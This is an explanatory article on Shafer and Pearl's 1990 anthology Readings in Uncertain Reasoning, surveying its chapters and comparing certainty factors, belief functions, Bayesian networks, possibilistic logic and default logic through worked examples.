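# Readings in Uncertain Reasoning (1990), edited by Glenn Shafer and Judea Pearl

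## What is the book, and how did its editors frame the subject?

Shafer and Pearl's *Readings in Uncertain Reasoning* (1990) is an anthology of articles on how a computer program, or a person, should draw conclusions from inconclusive evidence. Morgan Kaufmann of San Mateo, California, published the 768-page book. The title page also credits "a contribution by Paul R. Cohen", an artificial intelligence researcher who was responsible for one chapter. The book belongs to a series on representation and reasoning overseen by Ronald Brachman of AT&T Bell Laboratories. Earlier books in the series included collections of readings on knowledge representation and on nonmonotonic reasoning (in which a new fact can force a reasoner to withdraw an earlier conclusion), and Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988).

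The editors favored different approaches to uncertain reasoning. Shafer, a statistician at the University of Kansas, had founded the theory of belief functions in a 1976 book. A belief function measures how far evidence supports each set of possible answers, and support for A and support for not-A may sum to less than 1. Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was the leading advocate of Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables whose arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable, define a joint probability distribution. In his 1988 book, Pearl presented probability as a language for partial belief and used it to interpret the competing approaches, including belief functions. Shafer (2016) recalled in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* that the two were friends, but they also argued in print. In the year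 the anthology appeared, Shenoy and Biswas (1990) published position papers by both men in a journal issue on belief functions, and Pearl (1990) used his to question the theory.

### Probability and its two readings

A probability is a number between 0, for something certainly false, and 1, for something certainly true. The basic operation for learning from evidence is conditioning, which means changing the probability of A to P(A and B)/P(B) on learning B. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that 8 of those 10 have a rash, as do 99 of the 990 healthy patients. The prior probability of disease, meaning its probability before considering the evidence, is 1% for each patient. Once a doctor sees that a patient has the rash, only the 107 patients with a rash matter, and 8 of them are ill, so the probability rises to about 7.5%. The disease is still unlikely, even though the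 rash is eight times as common among the sick as among the healthy, because the disease was so rare to begin with.

People agree on that arithmetic but dispute what the numbers refer to. Frequentists take a probability to be a property of a population of similar events, such as the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses. Bayesians, or subjectivists, take it to be a person's degree of belief given what that person knows. With plenty of data, the two camps tend to reach the same figure. They disagree about events that belong to no obvious repeatable series. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), gave the example of someone discovering a room-temperature superconductor before 2000. A subjectivist will assign a probability to that event, but a frequentist will not.

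### Why AI researchers had turned away from probability

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions in a specialist field from knowledge that human experts supply, often as if-then rules. Medicine was the most popular field, and medical knowledge is often qualified by words like "usually" and "suggests". The first diagnostic programs, in the 1960s, handled this uncertainty with ordinary probability, and they ran into trouble partly because the method required so many numbers. If a patient may have any combination of n diseases, there are 2ⁿ possible diagnoses. The program needs a prior probability for each diagnosis, and the probability of every pattern of findings given that diagnosis. With ten diseases and ten yes-or-no findings, a complete specification takes 1,023 numbers for the priors and more than a million for the findings.

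Builders got around this by assuming that a patient has exactly one of the diseases and that, given the disease, the findings are independent of each other. With these assumptions, the same problem needs only 109 numbers. Critics called the scheme "Idiot's Bayes", though it could work very well. Henrion and colleagues cite a program for acute abdominal pain that averaged over 90% correct diagnoses, compared with 65% to 80% for expert physicians. Enthusiasm still faded in the early 1970s, which Henrion and colleagues blame on clumsy user interfaces, the restrictive assumptions, and a feeling that such a rigid calculation had little in common with how experts reason and explain themselves.

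If-then rules looked like a better fit, and the researchers who adopted them often had little training in probability. To express partial confidence, they attached numbers to the rules. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections, attached certainty factors, numbers between -1 and 1, to its rules and conclusions. PROSPECTOR, which helped geologists look for mineral deposits, used a scheme closer to probability but not fully consistent with it. Both programs' developers regarded their methods as approximations to a probabilistic ideal they thought unattainable.

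Other proposals deliberately broke with probability. Lotfi Zadeh promoted fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership in a category, and with them possibility theory, which combines degrees by maximum and minimum instead of by addition and multiplication. Some researchers wanted no numbers at all. Shafer dates AI's discovery of belief functions to a conference in Vancouver in August 1981, where three papers from California laboratories recommended his 1976 book as the way to reason under uncertainty. Hardly anyone outside statistics and philosophy had noticed the book before then. By 1985 there was a dedicated meeting, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, attended by Zadeh, Shafer and what Shafer calls "the usual quota of impassioned Bayesians." Meanwhile, probability was becoming more popular again within AI because Bayesian networks let a builder state which variables depend on which,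 without the crude assumptions of the 1960s programs. The anthology appeared during this revival, when its outcome was still uncertain.

### Nine chapters, 48 articles

The first chapter is a joint introduction by the editors. The other eight hold 48 articles, each chapter with an introduction of its own.

| Chapter | Subject | Introduction by | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Shafer and Pearl | none |
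| 2 | The meaning of probability | Shafer | 5 |
| 3 | Decision making | Shafer | 6 |
| 4 | Architectures for reasoning under uncertainty | Cohen | 5 |
| 5 | Numerical uncertainty in expert systems | Pearl | 6 |
| 6 | The Bayesian approach | Pearl | 6 |
| 7 | Belief functions | Shafer | 7 |
| 8 | Non-numerical approaches to plausible inference | Shafer and Pearl | 5 |
| 9 | Integrating probability and logic | Pearl | 8 |

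Chapter 2 contains very little AI. It opens with Leonard Savage, one of the chief defenders of subjective probability. It also includes the statistician Bradley Efron's "Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?" and a famous article on errors of judgment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Chapter 3 moves from belief to choice. Warner North's tutorial explains decision theory, in which the best action is the one with the highest expected value to the person choosing. Ross Shachter shows how to compute with influence diagrams, which are networks that include decisions and values as well as uncertain quantities.

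Cohen's chapter is about how a program should act under uncertainty. One article describes a therapy planner that combines decision theory with AI techniques. Another, Rodney Brooks's "A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot", describes a control system that uses layers of simple behaviours and computes no probabilities. Its inclusion suggests that Cohen considered a program's organisation itself a way of coping with uncertainty.

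Chapter 5, read in order, gives a short history of the field. It starts with MYCIN's certainty factors, described by Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, and the scheme behind PROSPECTOR. David Heckerman then tries to give certainty factors a probabilistic meaning, and the chapter ends with HUGIN, a Danish software package for building Bayesian networks. Chapter 6 supplies the theory that made such software possible, above all in Pearl's "Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks" and an article by Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter. Both concern local computation, which handles many variables by passing messages between small groups of them, without building the full joint distribution. Chapter 7 covers the theory of belief functions, with contributions from Arthur Dempster, whose statistical work Shafer had built on, and from Jean Gordon and Shortliffe, who introduce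 the theory to AI readers.

Chapter 8 covers non-numerical approaches. Raymond Reiter surveys nonmonotonic reasoning, while Michael Sullivan and Cohen describe a program that records its reasons for and against a conclusion instead of using a numerical score. The last chapter presents attempts to combine the numerical and non-numerical traditions. Nils Nilsson attaches probabilities to the sentences of formal logic, and Michael Wellman's qualitative networks show whether one variable makes another more or less likely, but not by how much.

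Pearl wrote or co-wrote seven of the 48 articles, and Shafer five. Each introduced the chapter on his own method. Pearl wrote three of the six Bayesian articles, and Shafer wrote or co-wrote three of the seven on belief functions. Shafer's chapter also includes a conceptual analysis of belief functions by Pearl, but Pearl's chapter has nothing by Shafer. Shortliffe is the third most frequent author, with four articles that range from certainty factors to belief functions and decision theory. This variety suggests that people building practical systems could move freely between the camps.

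The book gives little room to fuzzy methods. Cohen's chapter includes an article by Piero Bonissone on triangular norms, a family of rules for combining degrees of truth, and the book ends with an introduction to possibilistic and fuzzy logics by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade. It includes nothing by Zadeh himself, which is odd in a survey of a field where, by Shafer's own account, Zadeh was having considerable success in winning converts. Shafer knew this work. In 1984 he had given a long paper at a fuzzy-systems conference in Hawaii that discussed possibility measures alongside Bayesian methods and belief functions. Perhaps the editors thought one good introduction was enough. The book's balance reflects their interests, and a newcomer in 1990 would have thought fuzzy logic more marginal than it was.

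### The statisticians' quarrel, turned around

Shafer and Pearl placed the meaning of probability ahead of all the technical chapters, and Shafer's introduction to chapter 2 argues that the statisticians' old debate about it matters to AI. Anyone who enters 0.8 into an expert system needs to know what the number means, because a frequency has to be found in records and a degree of belief has to be obtained by asking someone. Shafer sided with neither camp. As a student he had found the subjectivists' arguments about rationality as unconvincing as the frequentist methods his teachers at Berkeley used.

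The dispute between frequentists and Bayesians takes a somewhat different form in AI. When statisticians study how often a drug works, they use a model that gives the probability of seeing 14 recoveries among 20 patients for any given recovery rate. Both camps usually treat that model as objective. Frequentists reject the prior, the probabilities assigned to the various recovery rates before the trial, because it is a matter of opinion. Shafer argues that everyday problems tend to reverse this pattern. A physician may have good records of how common appendicitis is, but only personal judgment about how probable this patient's particular mix of complaints would be if appendicitis were the cause. The prior is then objective and the model subjective, so the usual frequentist objection would apply to the model instead of the prior.

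*Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment of this kind. Subjects read short personality sketches of several people, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and gave the probability that each sketch described an engineer. Some subjects were told that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the rest were told the reverse. The prior therefore came from a simple count, but subjects could only guess how well each sketch fitted an engineer.

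The design is clever because the experimenters did not need to know the right answer for any sketch. By Bayes' rule, which is another form of conditioning, the odds after reading a sketch equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more probable the sketch is for an engineer than for a lawyer. The first group should arrive at odds of (70/30) × L and the second at (30/70) × L. Dividing the first by the second cancels L, so for any sketch the first group's odds should be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.44, times the second's. If a sketch seems twice as probable for an engineer as for a lawyer (L = 2), the probability that it describes an engineer should be about 0.82 in the first group and 0.46 in the second.

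The two groups gave essentially the same probabilities. They knew how to use the proportions, since they correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3 when they had no sketch. But one sketch described a 30-year-old man called Dick only as married without children, able, motivated and well liked. The experimenters intended this to give no information about his profession, yet subjects in both groups put the probability that he was an engineer at 0.5. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people judge by how closely a description resembles the stereotype and neglect the prior. The argument depends on the subjects believing that the sketches were drawn at random. Someone who suspected that the experimenters had picked them would have less reason to rely on the proportions.

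Shafer's introduction distinguishes between reading probability theory as normative, a standard for how people ought to reason, and as descriptive, an account of how they do reason. The implications for a program depend on which reading one adopts. The experiment with engineers and lawyers is strong evidence against the descriptive reading, but it does not undermine the normative one, just as people's mistakes in long division do not undermine the rules of arithmetic. Shafer's own position, that people construct probabilities by comparing their evidence with games of chance, does not fit neatly into either reading.

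The distinction had practical consequences in AI. Advocates of certainty factors and fuzzy sets sometimes cited this kind of psychology to argue that if people do not reason by probability, a program that imitates experts need not either. Henrion and colleagues answered that there was virtually no evidence that the alternatives matched human thinking any better, and that the purpose of such a program is to improve on unaided judgment, much as a calculator improves on mental arithmetic. The second reply is stronger because it would hold even if someone found a calculus that reproduced human errors perfectly. It also affects what a builder should ask an expert. An expert who neglects priors will answer "how likely is it that Dick is an engineer?" poorly, so it is safer to take the prior from the head count and ask the expert only how well the sketch fits each profession.

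## How do the main methods in the book work?

One small problem is enough to compare most of the methods. Two witnesses, Ann and Ben, report independently on whether some event happened. Ann is reliable with probability 0.9 and Ben with probability 0.8. A reliable witness reports the truth. An unreliable witness might say anything, so the report is worthless as evidence, though it may happen to be true. In one version, both say the event happened. In the other, Ann says it happened and Ben says it did not.

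### Certainty factors

In MYCIN, the rule "if Ann says the event happened, it happened" would have a certainty factor of 0.9, and the same rule for Ben would have 0.8. When two rules with factors x and y support the same conclusion, Shortliffe and Buchanan's formula gives x + y − xy, which here is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.98. Ann's report leaves a gap of 0.1 below certainty, and Ben's closes 80% of it. The order of the reports doesn't matter, and the total can never exceed 1.

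For conflicting evidence, the 1975 version kept separate totals for and against a conclusion and subtracted one from the other, giving 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the MYCIN team's retrospective chapter, explains why this caused trouble in practice. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total in favour to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN ignored anything below 0.2, so one contrary finding could cancel any amount of support. From about 1977 the program used a formula by Bill van Melle, which divides the sum of the two factors by 1 − min(|x|, |y|). With this formula, the 0.199 becomes more than 0.99, and the result for Ann and Ben's disagreement becomes 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

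The meaning of these numbers was less clear. Shortliffe and Buchanan intended a certainty factor to measure a change in belief and defined it in terms of probabilities. If evidence E raises the probability of hypothesis H, the factor is (P(H given E) − P(H))/(1 − P(H)), the share of the remaining doubt that E removes. If E lowers the probability, the divisor is P(H). Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that this definition makes the result depend on the order of the evidence. For example, if the probability starts at 0.4, a factor of 0.7 raises it to 0.82, and a factor of −0.5 then lowers it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

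Heckerman therefore dropped the definition and kept the properties that its inventors had wanted, such as indifference to order. A certainty factor with those properties, if it has a probabilistic meaning, must be a function of the likelihood ratio L, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Infinitely many functions qualify. One of them, 1 − 1/L for supporting evidence and L − 1 for opposing evidence, fits van Melle's formula exactly but not the 1975 subtraction. Under this function, Ann's 0.9 stands for L = 10 and Ben's 0.8 for L = 5. When they agree, the ratios multiply to 50, and the combined certainty factor is 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. When they disagree, Ben's ratio becomes 1/5, so the product is 2 and the combined factor is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

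The two readings can give very different probabilities. If an event has a prior probability of 1%, a certainty factor of 0.98 raises it to about 98% under the 1975 definition but only about 34% under the likelihood-ratio reading. MYCIN's builders had asked experts questions like "how strongly do you believe in H?", which fit either reading. Some factors also reflected how harmful a mistake would be. The rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burn patients partly because that infection is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics.

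Heckerman's reading also showed that the formula requires the items of evidence to be independent of each other, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The second condition is severe when there are more than two possible answers. Heckerman's later survey, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, uses the example of identifying an aircraft from its speed, size and heat plume. These clues may well be independent for any one type of aircraft, but "not a Boeing 747" covers everything from crop dusters to fighters. Among these, a low speed suggests a light plane, which makes a small fuselage more likely too. The "Idiot's Bayes" programs of the 1960s needed independence only within each disease, so in this respect the certainty-factor model required a stronger assumption than the method it was meant to improve on. The rules must also form a tree, with no more than one path from any piece of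 evidence to a conclusion, and MYCIN's did not. Heckerman concluded that the model's assumptions "are rarely true in practical applications".

### Belief functions

Shafer's theory begins with a frame of discernment, a list of possible answers of which exactly one is true. Here the frame is {happened, did not happen}. A mass function distributes a total of 1 over sets of answers. The mass on a set supports the claim that the answer is in that set, but no more specific claim. Ann's report puts 0.9 on {happened}. The other 0.1 goes to the whole frame, because if Ann is unreliable, her report doesn't rule out either answer.

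The belief in a set A is the total mass on non-empty subsets of A. Its plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap A, which equals 1 minus the belief in not-A. After Ann's report, "happened" has belief 0.9 and plausibility 1, while "did not happen" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.1. A probability distribution that gave 0.9 to "happened" would have to give the remaining 0.1 to "did not happen".

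Dempster's rule combines two independent mass functions by multiplying every mass in one by every mass in the other. Each product goes to the answers that the two sets have in common. For the witnesses there are four products:

| Ann | Ben | Product | Both say it happened | Ben says it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reliable | reliable | 0.72 | happened | impossible |
| reliable | unreliable | 0.18 | happened | happened |
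| unreliable | reliable | 0.08 | happened | did not happen |
| unreliable | unreliable | 0.02 | uncommitted | uncommitted |

If the witnesses agree, the belief that the event happened is 0.72 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.98, the same as with certainty factors. If they contradict each other, they cannot both be reliable, so the rule discards the 0.72 and divides the other products by the remaining 0.28. This assigns about 0.64 to "happened" and 0.29 to "did not happen", and leaves 0.07 uncommitted. The combined mass on A is the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs B and C whose intersection is A, divided by 1 − K, where K is the sum of the discarded products.

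Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, follows Shafer in explaining the division as ordinary conditioning, applied to the witnesses' reliability rather than to the event. Before the witnesses speak, their reliabilities are independent. The contradiction then shows that at least one witness is unreliable, which lowers Ann's chance of being reliable from 0.9 to 0.64 and Ben's from 0.8 to 0.29. If both had been certain to be reliable, K would be 1 and the rule would be undefined. Shafer and Pearl disagreed about whether this reasoning justifies the resulting degrees of belief.

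Putting mass on sets is more useful in diagnosis than in questions with only two possible answers, because a finding often points to a group of diseases. Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, consider a patient with jaundice whose illness must be hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. One finding supports {hepatitis, cirrhosis} to degree 0.6. Another counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7, and so supports the set of the other three to that degree. Cirrhosis is the only disease in both sets, so it receives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, although neither finding singled it out. If a third finding supports hepatitis to degree 0.8, then K is 0.56, and after dividing by 1 − K, hepatitis has a belief of about 0.55 and a plausibility of about 0.68. The calculation can become very large, because a frame with n answers has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. Gordon and Shortliffe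 thought it manageable for MYCIN because the program's rules produced only very simple mass functions, but they had not put the theory into the program.

### Bayesian updating and the burglar alarm

To solve the witness problem, a Bayesian needs the prior probability of the event and the chance that each witness would report it falsely, as well as the figures 0.9 and 0.8. Suppose Ann reports the event with probability 0.9 if it happened and 0.1 if it did not, and for Ben the figures are 0.8 and 0.2. Their likelihood ratios are 9 and 4. With a prior of 50%, two agreeing reports give odds of 36 to 1, or 97%. With a prior of 1%, the same reports give odds of 36 to 99, or 27%. If Ben contradicts Ann, his likelihood ratio becomes 1/4, and the probability of the event is 69% with the 50% prior and 2% with the 1% prior.

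The rate of false reports matters just as much. If the prior stays at 1% but the probability of reporting an event that never happened is only 0.01 for Ann and 0.02 for Ben, their agreement makes the event about 97% probable instead of 27%. So the 0.98 that both earlier methods produce does not correspond to any particular probability without this information.

Real problems have many variables, and Pearl's message passing keeps the calculation local. Take a chain in which a burglary may set off an alarm, and the alarm may prompt a neighbour to call:

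- The probability of a burglary is 0.01.
- The probability of an alarm is 0.95 with a burglary and 0.01 without one.
- The probability of a call is 0.9 with an alarm and 0.05 without one.

When the neighbour calls, a message travels up the chain from the call to the alarm. It is a pair of numbers, 0.9 and 0.05, the probability of the call with and without an alarm. The alarm's own table converts these into the probability of the call with and without a burglary:

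- With a burglary: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.8575.
- Without a burglary: 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585.

Multiplying by the priors gives 0.01 × 0.8575 = 0.0086 for a burglary and 0.99 × 0.0585 = 0.0579 for no burglary. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives a probability of about 0.13 for a burglary.

A message also travels down the chain from causes to effects. Before the call, the burglary's prior gives the alarm a probability of 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0194. Combining this with the message from the call raises the alarm's probability to about 0.26. At each variable, the program multiplies the support from causes by the support from effects and rescales the result. Each step uses only a variable and its neighbours in the graph.

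The graph also handles evidence that comes through a common source. Suppose a second neighbour calls, with the same probabilities as the first, and the two calls are independent once the alarm's state is known. The probability of a burglary rises to about 0.42. No number of calls can raise it above 0.49, the probability when the alarm is known to have sounded, because the calls are evidence of a burglary only through the alarm. Heckerman's survey describes a similar case with certainty factors of 0.5 and 0.9 for two neighbours' calls and 0.99 for the step from alarm to burglary, which give a combined factor of 0.94 for a burglary.

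Certainty factors do worse when an effect has two possible causes. If the alarm is sensitive to earthquakes and the radio reports one, an alarm becomes more likely but a burglary becomes less likely, because the earthquake would explain the alarm. A rule "if alarm, then burglary" raises belief in a burglary even when the alarm became more likely because of the earthquake. Heckerman considers adding a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary, but that rule would also apply when no neighbour has called about the alarm, and then news of an earthquake should not change the probability of burglary. A Bayesian network handles both cases correctly without a special rule.

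### Graphs with loops

This kind of message passing is exact only if there is a single route between any two variables. Suppose an earthquake can also damage the telephone line and so prevent a call. The earthquake now affects the call by two routes, through the alarm and through the line. Messages can circulate around the loop these routes form, and the program would count the same evidence more than once. Pearl's 1988 book discusses three remedies: grouping variables into clusters, reasoning separately under each assumed value of a variable in the loop, and estimating the answer by random simulation.

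Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's article is the classic treatment of clustering. Their procedure first links any two variables that directly cause the same effect, then ignores the direction of the arrows. Next it adds links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it. The largest sets of variables that are all linked to one another, called cliques, can then form a tree, and messages pass between neighbouring cliques.

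In the example, burglary and earthquake both cause the alarm, so they are linked to each other. The alarm and the telephone line are also linked, because both affect the call. No further links are needed. The cliques are {burglary, earthquake, alarm}, {earthquake, alarm, line} and {alarm, line, call}, and they form a chain in which neighbours share two variables. The loop now lies inside the cliques, so messages between them no longer circulate.

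The answers are exact, but the amount of computation depends on the size of the largest clique. A clique of k yes-or-no variables needs a table of 2ᵏ entries. A network of 30 such variables has more than a billion joint states, but if no clique has more than five variables, no table needs more than 32 entries. If the variables are so densely connected that one clique contains 25 of them, its table has over 33 million entries, and the method saves much less computation.

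### What Cox's argument assumes

None of this explains why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability in the first place. The anthology reprints an argument for that by the physicist Richard Cox, first published in 1946. Cox showed that a few apparently modest requirements on any measure of belief force it to be probability, or a rescaled version of it. Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz, in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, brought the result to the attention of AI researchers and listed seven assumptions behind it:

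1. Propositions are precise enough to be definitely true or false.
2. A single real number, which can vary continuously, expresses a degree of belief.
3. Every well-defined proposition has a degree of belief.
4. Belief in one proposition can depend on what else the reasoner believes.
5. Belief in "Q and R" depends only on belief in Q and belief in R given Q.
6. Belief in not-Q depends only on belief in Q, and falls as belief in Q rises.
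7. Logically equivalent propositions receive equal belief.

The list makes it easier to see where each rival departs from probability. Zadeh's fuzzy logic gives up the first assumption, since it allows vague statements like "the ball is large". Another version of fuzzy logic breaks the fifth by giving "Q and R" the smaller of the degrees assigned to Q and to R, so it would assign a degree of 0.5 to a fair coin landing both heads and tails. Horvitz and colleagues thought belief functions differed from probability essentially in the third assumption, because the theory lets a reasoner decline to assign a degree of belief to a well-defined hypothesis. The theory also uses two numbers, belief and plausibility, where Cox allows one.

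The coin example is a good argument against that version of fuzzy logic. The argument has less force against belief functions, because their supporters dispute the use of a single number. Someone who wants to distinguish strong but balanced evidence from no evidence will reject the second assumption, so Cox's proof gives them no reason to accept its conclusion.

### Possibilistic logic

Possibilistic logic gives each statement a degree of possibility and a degree of necessity, or certainty. The possibility of "p or q" is the larger of the possibilities of p and q. The necessity of p is 1 minus the possibility of not-p, so the necessity of "p and q" is the smaller of their two necessities. The possibility of "p and q" can be lower than the possibility of either p or q alone, so the logic avoids the absurd result with the coin.

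*Automated Reasoning Using Possibilistic Logic*, by Dubois, Lang and Prade, turns these rules into a method of automatic proof. A chain of reasoning is as certain as its weakest step, and a conclusion is as certain as its strongest proof. When Ann and Ben agree that the event happened, their reports give proofs of strength 0.9 and 0.8, so the conclusion has certainty 0.9. Ben's report adds nothing, and neither would a hundred more like it. This is clearly wrong if the witnesses are independent, but it is a sensible precaution if they may all have got their information from the same newspaper.

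If Ben contradicts Ann, their statements are inconsistent to degree 0.8, the smaller of their certainties. The method accepts only conclusions whose proof is stronger than the degree of inconsistency, so it accepts, with certainty 0.9, that the event happened. Ben's contrary report again has no effect. Only the order of the numbers decides which witness prevails, so certainties of 0.6 and 0.3 would lead to the same conclusion. Dubois and colleagues regarded this as an advantage because people's estimates of certainty are usually rough.

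A program that uses possibilistic logic can also withdraw a conclusion. Dubois and colleagues give the rule "birds fly" a certainty of 0.8 and the rule "birds that live in Antarctica do not fly" a certainty of 0.9. Given only that Tweety is a bird, the program infers that Tweety flies. If the fact that Tweety lives in Antarctica is added, it infers the opposite, because the second rule has the higher certainty. For this to work, the builder has to give the more specific rule the higher number.

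### Defaults and the penguin

Reiter's default logic, a form of nonmonotonic reasoning, uses no numbers. Its rules, called defaults, include a test of consistency. For example, if x is a bird and nothing known contradicts the assumption that x flies, we can conclude that x flies. In classical logic, "all birds fly" contradicts the existence of penguins. "All birds that are not penguins fly" avoids the contradiction but is of little use, because someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can't conclude that Tweety flies without first ruling out that Tweety is a penguin.

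Given only that Tweety is a bird, the default that birds fly lets a reasoner conclude that Tweety flies. If the reasoner then learns that Tweety is a penguin, and penguins certainly do not fly, the default fails its consistency test and the reasoner withdraws the conclusion. But if "penguins do not fly" is itself a default, the reasoner can apply either default first and block the other. This produces two acceptable sets of conclusions, one in which Tweety flies and one in which Tweety does not. The same problem arises when witnesses contradict each other and the default for each is that their reports are true. The system's builder can get the intended answer for penguins by writing the exception into the default about birds, but must do the same for ostriches and every other flightless bird.

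Pearl's probabilistic reading gives the intended answer without this. It takes "birds fly" to mean that a bird flies with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. A conclusion follows if its probability, given all the known facts, must approach 1 as ε approaches 0. Suppose that birds fly, penguins do not fly, and penguins are birds, each with probability at least 1 − ε. Then the probability that something flies, given that it is both a penguin and a bird, is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% for ε = 0.01 and approaches 0 as ε shrinks. The more specific default takes precedence because of how conditional probabilities work, so the builder does not have to rank the rules. The three statements can all hold, but only if penguins are a tiny fraction of birds.

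This reading is very cautious. It does not let us conclude that a red bird flies, because red birds might be another rare exception and no rule makes colour irrelevant. Pearl added conventions about relevance because otherwise almost any extra detail about Tweety would block a useful conclusion.

### What the builder has to supply

The methods differ as much in the information they need as in their answers. For the two witnesses, the requirements and results are:

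| Method | Information needed | Both say it happened | Ben says it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty factors (from about 1977) | one factor per witness | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Belief functions | the chance that each witness is reliable | belief 0.98 | beliefs 0.64 for, 0.29 against |
| Bayesian updating | a prior, and each witness's rates of true and false reports | 27% or 97% | 2% or 69% |
| Possibilistic logic | a ranking of the witnesses | certainty 0.9 | certainty 0.9 |
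| Default logic | a rule that each report is normally true | happened | two rival sets of conclusions |

The Bayesian figures assume priors of 1% and 50%, with false-report rates of 0.1 and 0.2. Certainty factors and Dempster's rule also assume that the witnesses are independent, but no number represents that assumption.

MYCIN's developers knew that a sounder method would need more numbers. In 1976 Shortliffe proposed a version that also used priors, but the team never built it because time was short, the program was performing well, and some members preferred to ask experts for one number per rule instead of two or more. That one number was often harder to give, because MYCIN's rules run from symptom to disease, and physicians are more comfortable estimating how often a disease causes a symptom. Their estimate is also more stable, because the probability of a disease given a symptom changes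 whenever that disease, or another with the same symptom, becomes more common. In a Bayesian network, the expert can estimate how often the disease causes the symptom, and the program calculates the probability of the disease given the symptom.

In *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning* (1994), Dubois and Prade objected that a Bayesian network still requires precise numbers that nobody may have, such as the probability of "some other symptom" given "some other disease". They also pointed out that the method requires exactly enough numbers to fix one distribution, so the expert cannot give inconsistent answers that would reveal a mistake. One remedy they discuss is to accept ranges instead of exact probabilities. If the event's prior is known only to lie between 1% and 50%, two agreeing witnesses with the false-report rates in the table put its probability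 between 27% and 97%.

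## Where did Shafer and Pearl agree and disagree?

Shafer and Pearl agreed that an expert system needs more structure than a set of if-then rules, each with a number for its uncertainty. In his 1988 book, Pearl criticised "extensional" systems such as MYCIN, which calculate the uncertainty of a conclusion from the uncertainty of its parts, regardless of any other information in the program. He preferred "intensional" systems, which attach uncertainty to possible states of the world. Such a system can take into account that two neighbours' calls both depend on one alarm. Shafer reached a similar view through Dempster's rule, which applies only to independent items of evidence. If one clue suggests that a burglar was an insider and another that the burglar was tall, the analysis may also have to consider whether an insider could have stood on a stool. Otherwise, Shafer pointed out, it can't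 treat the uncertainties of the two clues as independent.

Shafer and Pearl disagreed about what the numbers mean and when a program may combine them. The anthology includes both positions, in "Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment" by Shafer and Tversky (chapter 2) and "Bayesian and Belief-Function Formalisms for Evidential Reasoning" by Pearl (chapter 7). The direct argument took place outside the book, beginning with the unrefereed position papers that Shenoy and Biswas published in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* in 1990. Shafer answered Pearl and the other contributors in "Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions" in 1992.

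### A shared method of computation

Chapter 7 also includes Prakash Shenoy and Shafer's axioms for local computation, which cover probabilities and belief functions alike. Shenoy and Shafer (2013), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Bayesian and Belief-function Propagation*, the online copy of a 1988 workshop paper, set out the same framework. It deals with "valuations", a general name for anything that carries information about a group of variables, such as a table of probabilities or a belief function. There are two operations:

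- **Combination** merges two valuations into one that covers all the variables in either. With probabilities, this means multiplying matching entries. With belief functions, it means Dempster's rule.
- **Marginalization** reduces a valuation to fewer variables. With probabilities, this means adding up the entries that differ only in the dropped variables. With belief functions, it means deleting the dropped variables from every set that carries mass. For example, mass on "burglary and alarm, or neither" becomes mass on "burglary or no burglary", which supports neither answer.

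Messages can pass locally if these operations satisfy three axioms:

1. Dropping variables in stages gives the same result as dropping them all at once.
2. The order and grouping of combinations make no difference.
3. If G covers the variables g and H covers the variables h, then (G ⊗ H)↓g = G ⊗ (H↓g∩h). Here ⊗ means combination and ↓ means marginalization to the variables that follow it.

The workshop version adds a trivial fourth axiom, that reducing a valuation to the variables it already covers leaves it unchanged.

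The third axiom is the most important, because it lets a program reduce H to the variables it shares with G before combining the two. For probabilities, this is the ordinary rule that ab + ac = a(b + c). In the burglar alarm example, suppose G covers burglary and alarm, and H covers alarm and call. The program can first reduce H to the alarm alone, so it doesn't need a table for all three variables. Once the neighbour has called, this reduction gives the pair 0.9 and 0.05, which is the message that Pearl's method sends up the chain.

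The groups of variables must also form a tree, in which any variable that belongs to two groups belongs to every group on the path between them. Shenoy and Shafer imagine a processor at each group. Once a processor has received messages from all its neighbours but one, it combines them with its own valuation, reduces the result to the variables it shares with the remaining neighbour, and sends it to that neighbour. The processors at the ends of the tree start. With ten groups, 18 messages are enough to give the answer for every group.

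Most earlier work had used conditional probability to justify propagation schemes. In *Probability Propagation*, Shafer and Shenoy (1990) argued that the method needs only a way to break the whole valuation into factors. These factors need not be conditional probabilities, so the method avoids some divisions and extends to other measures of belief.

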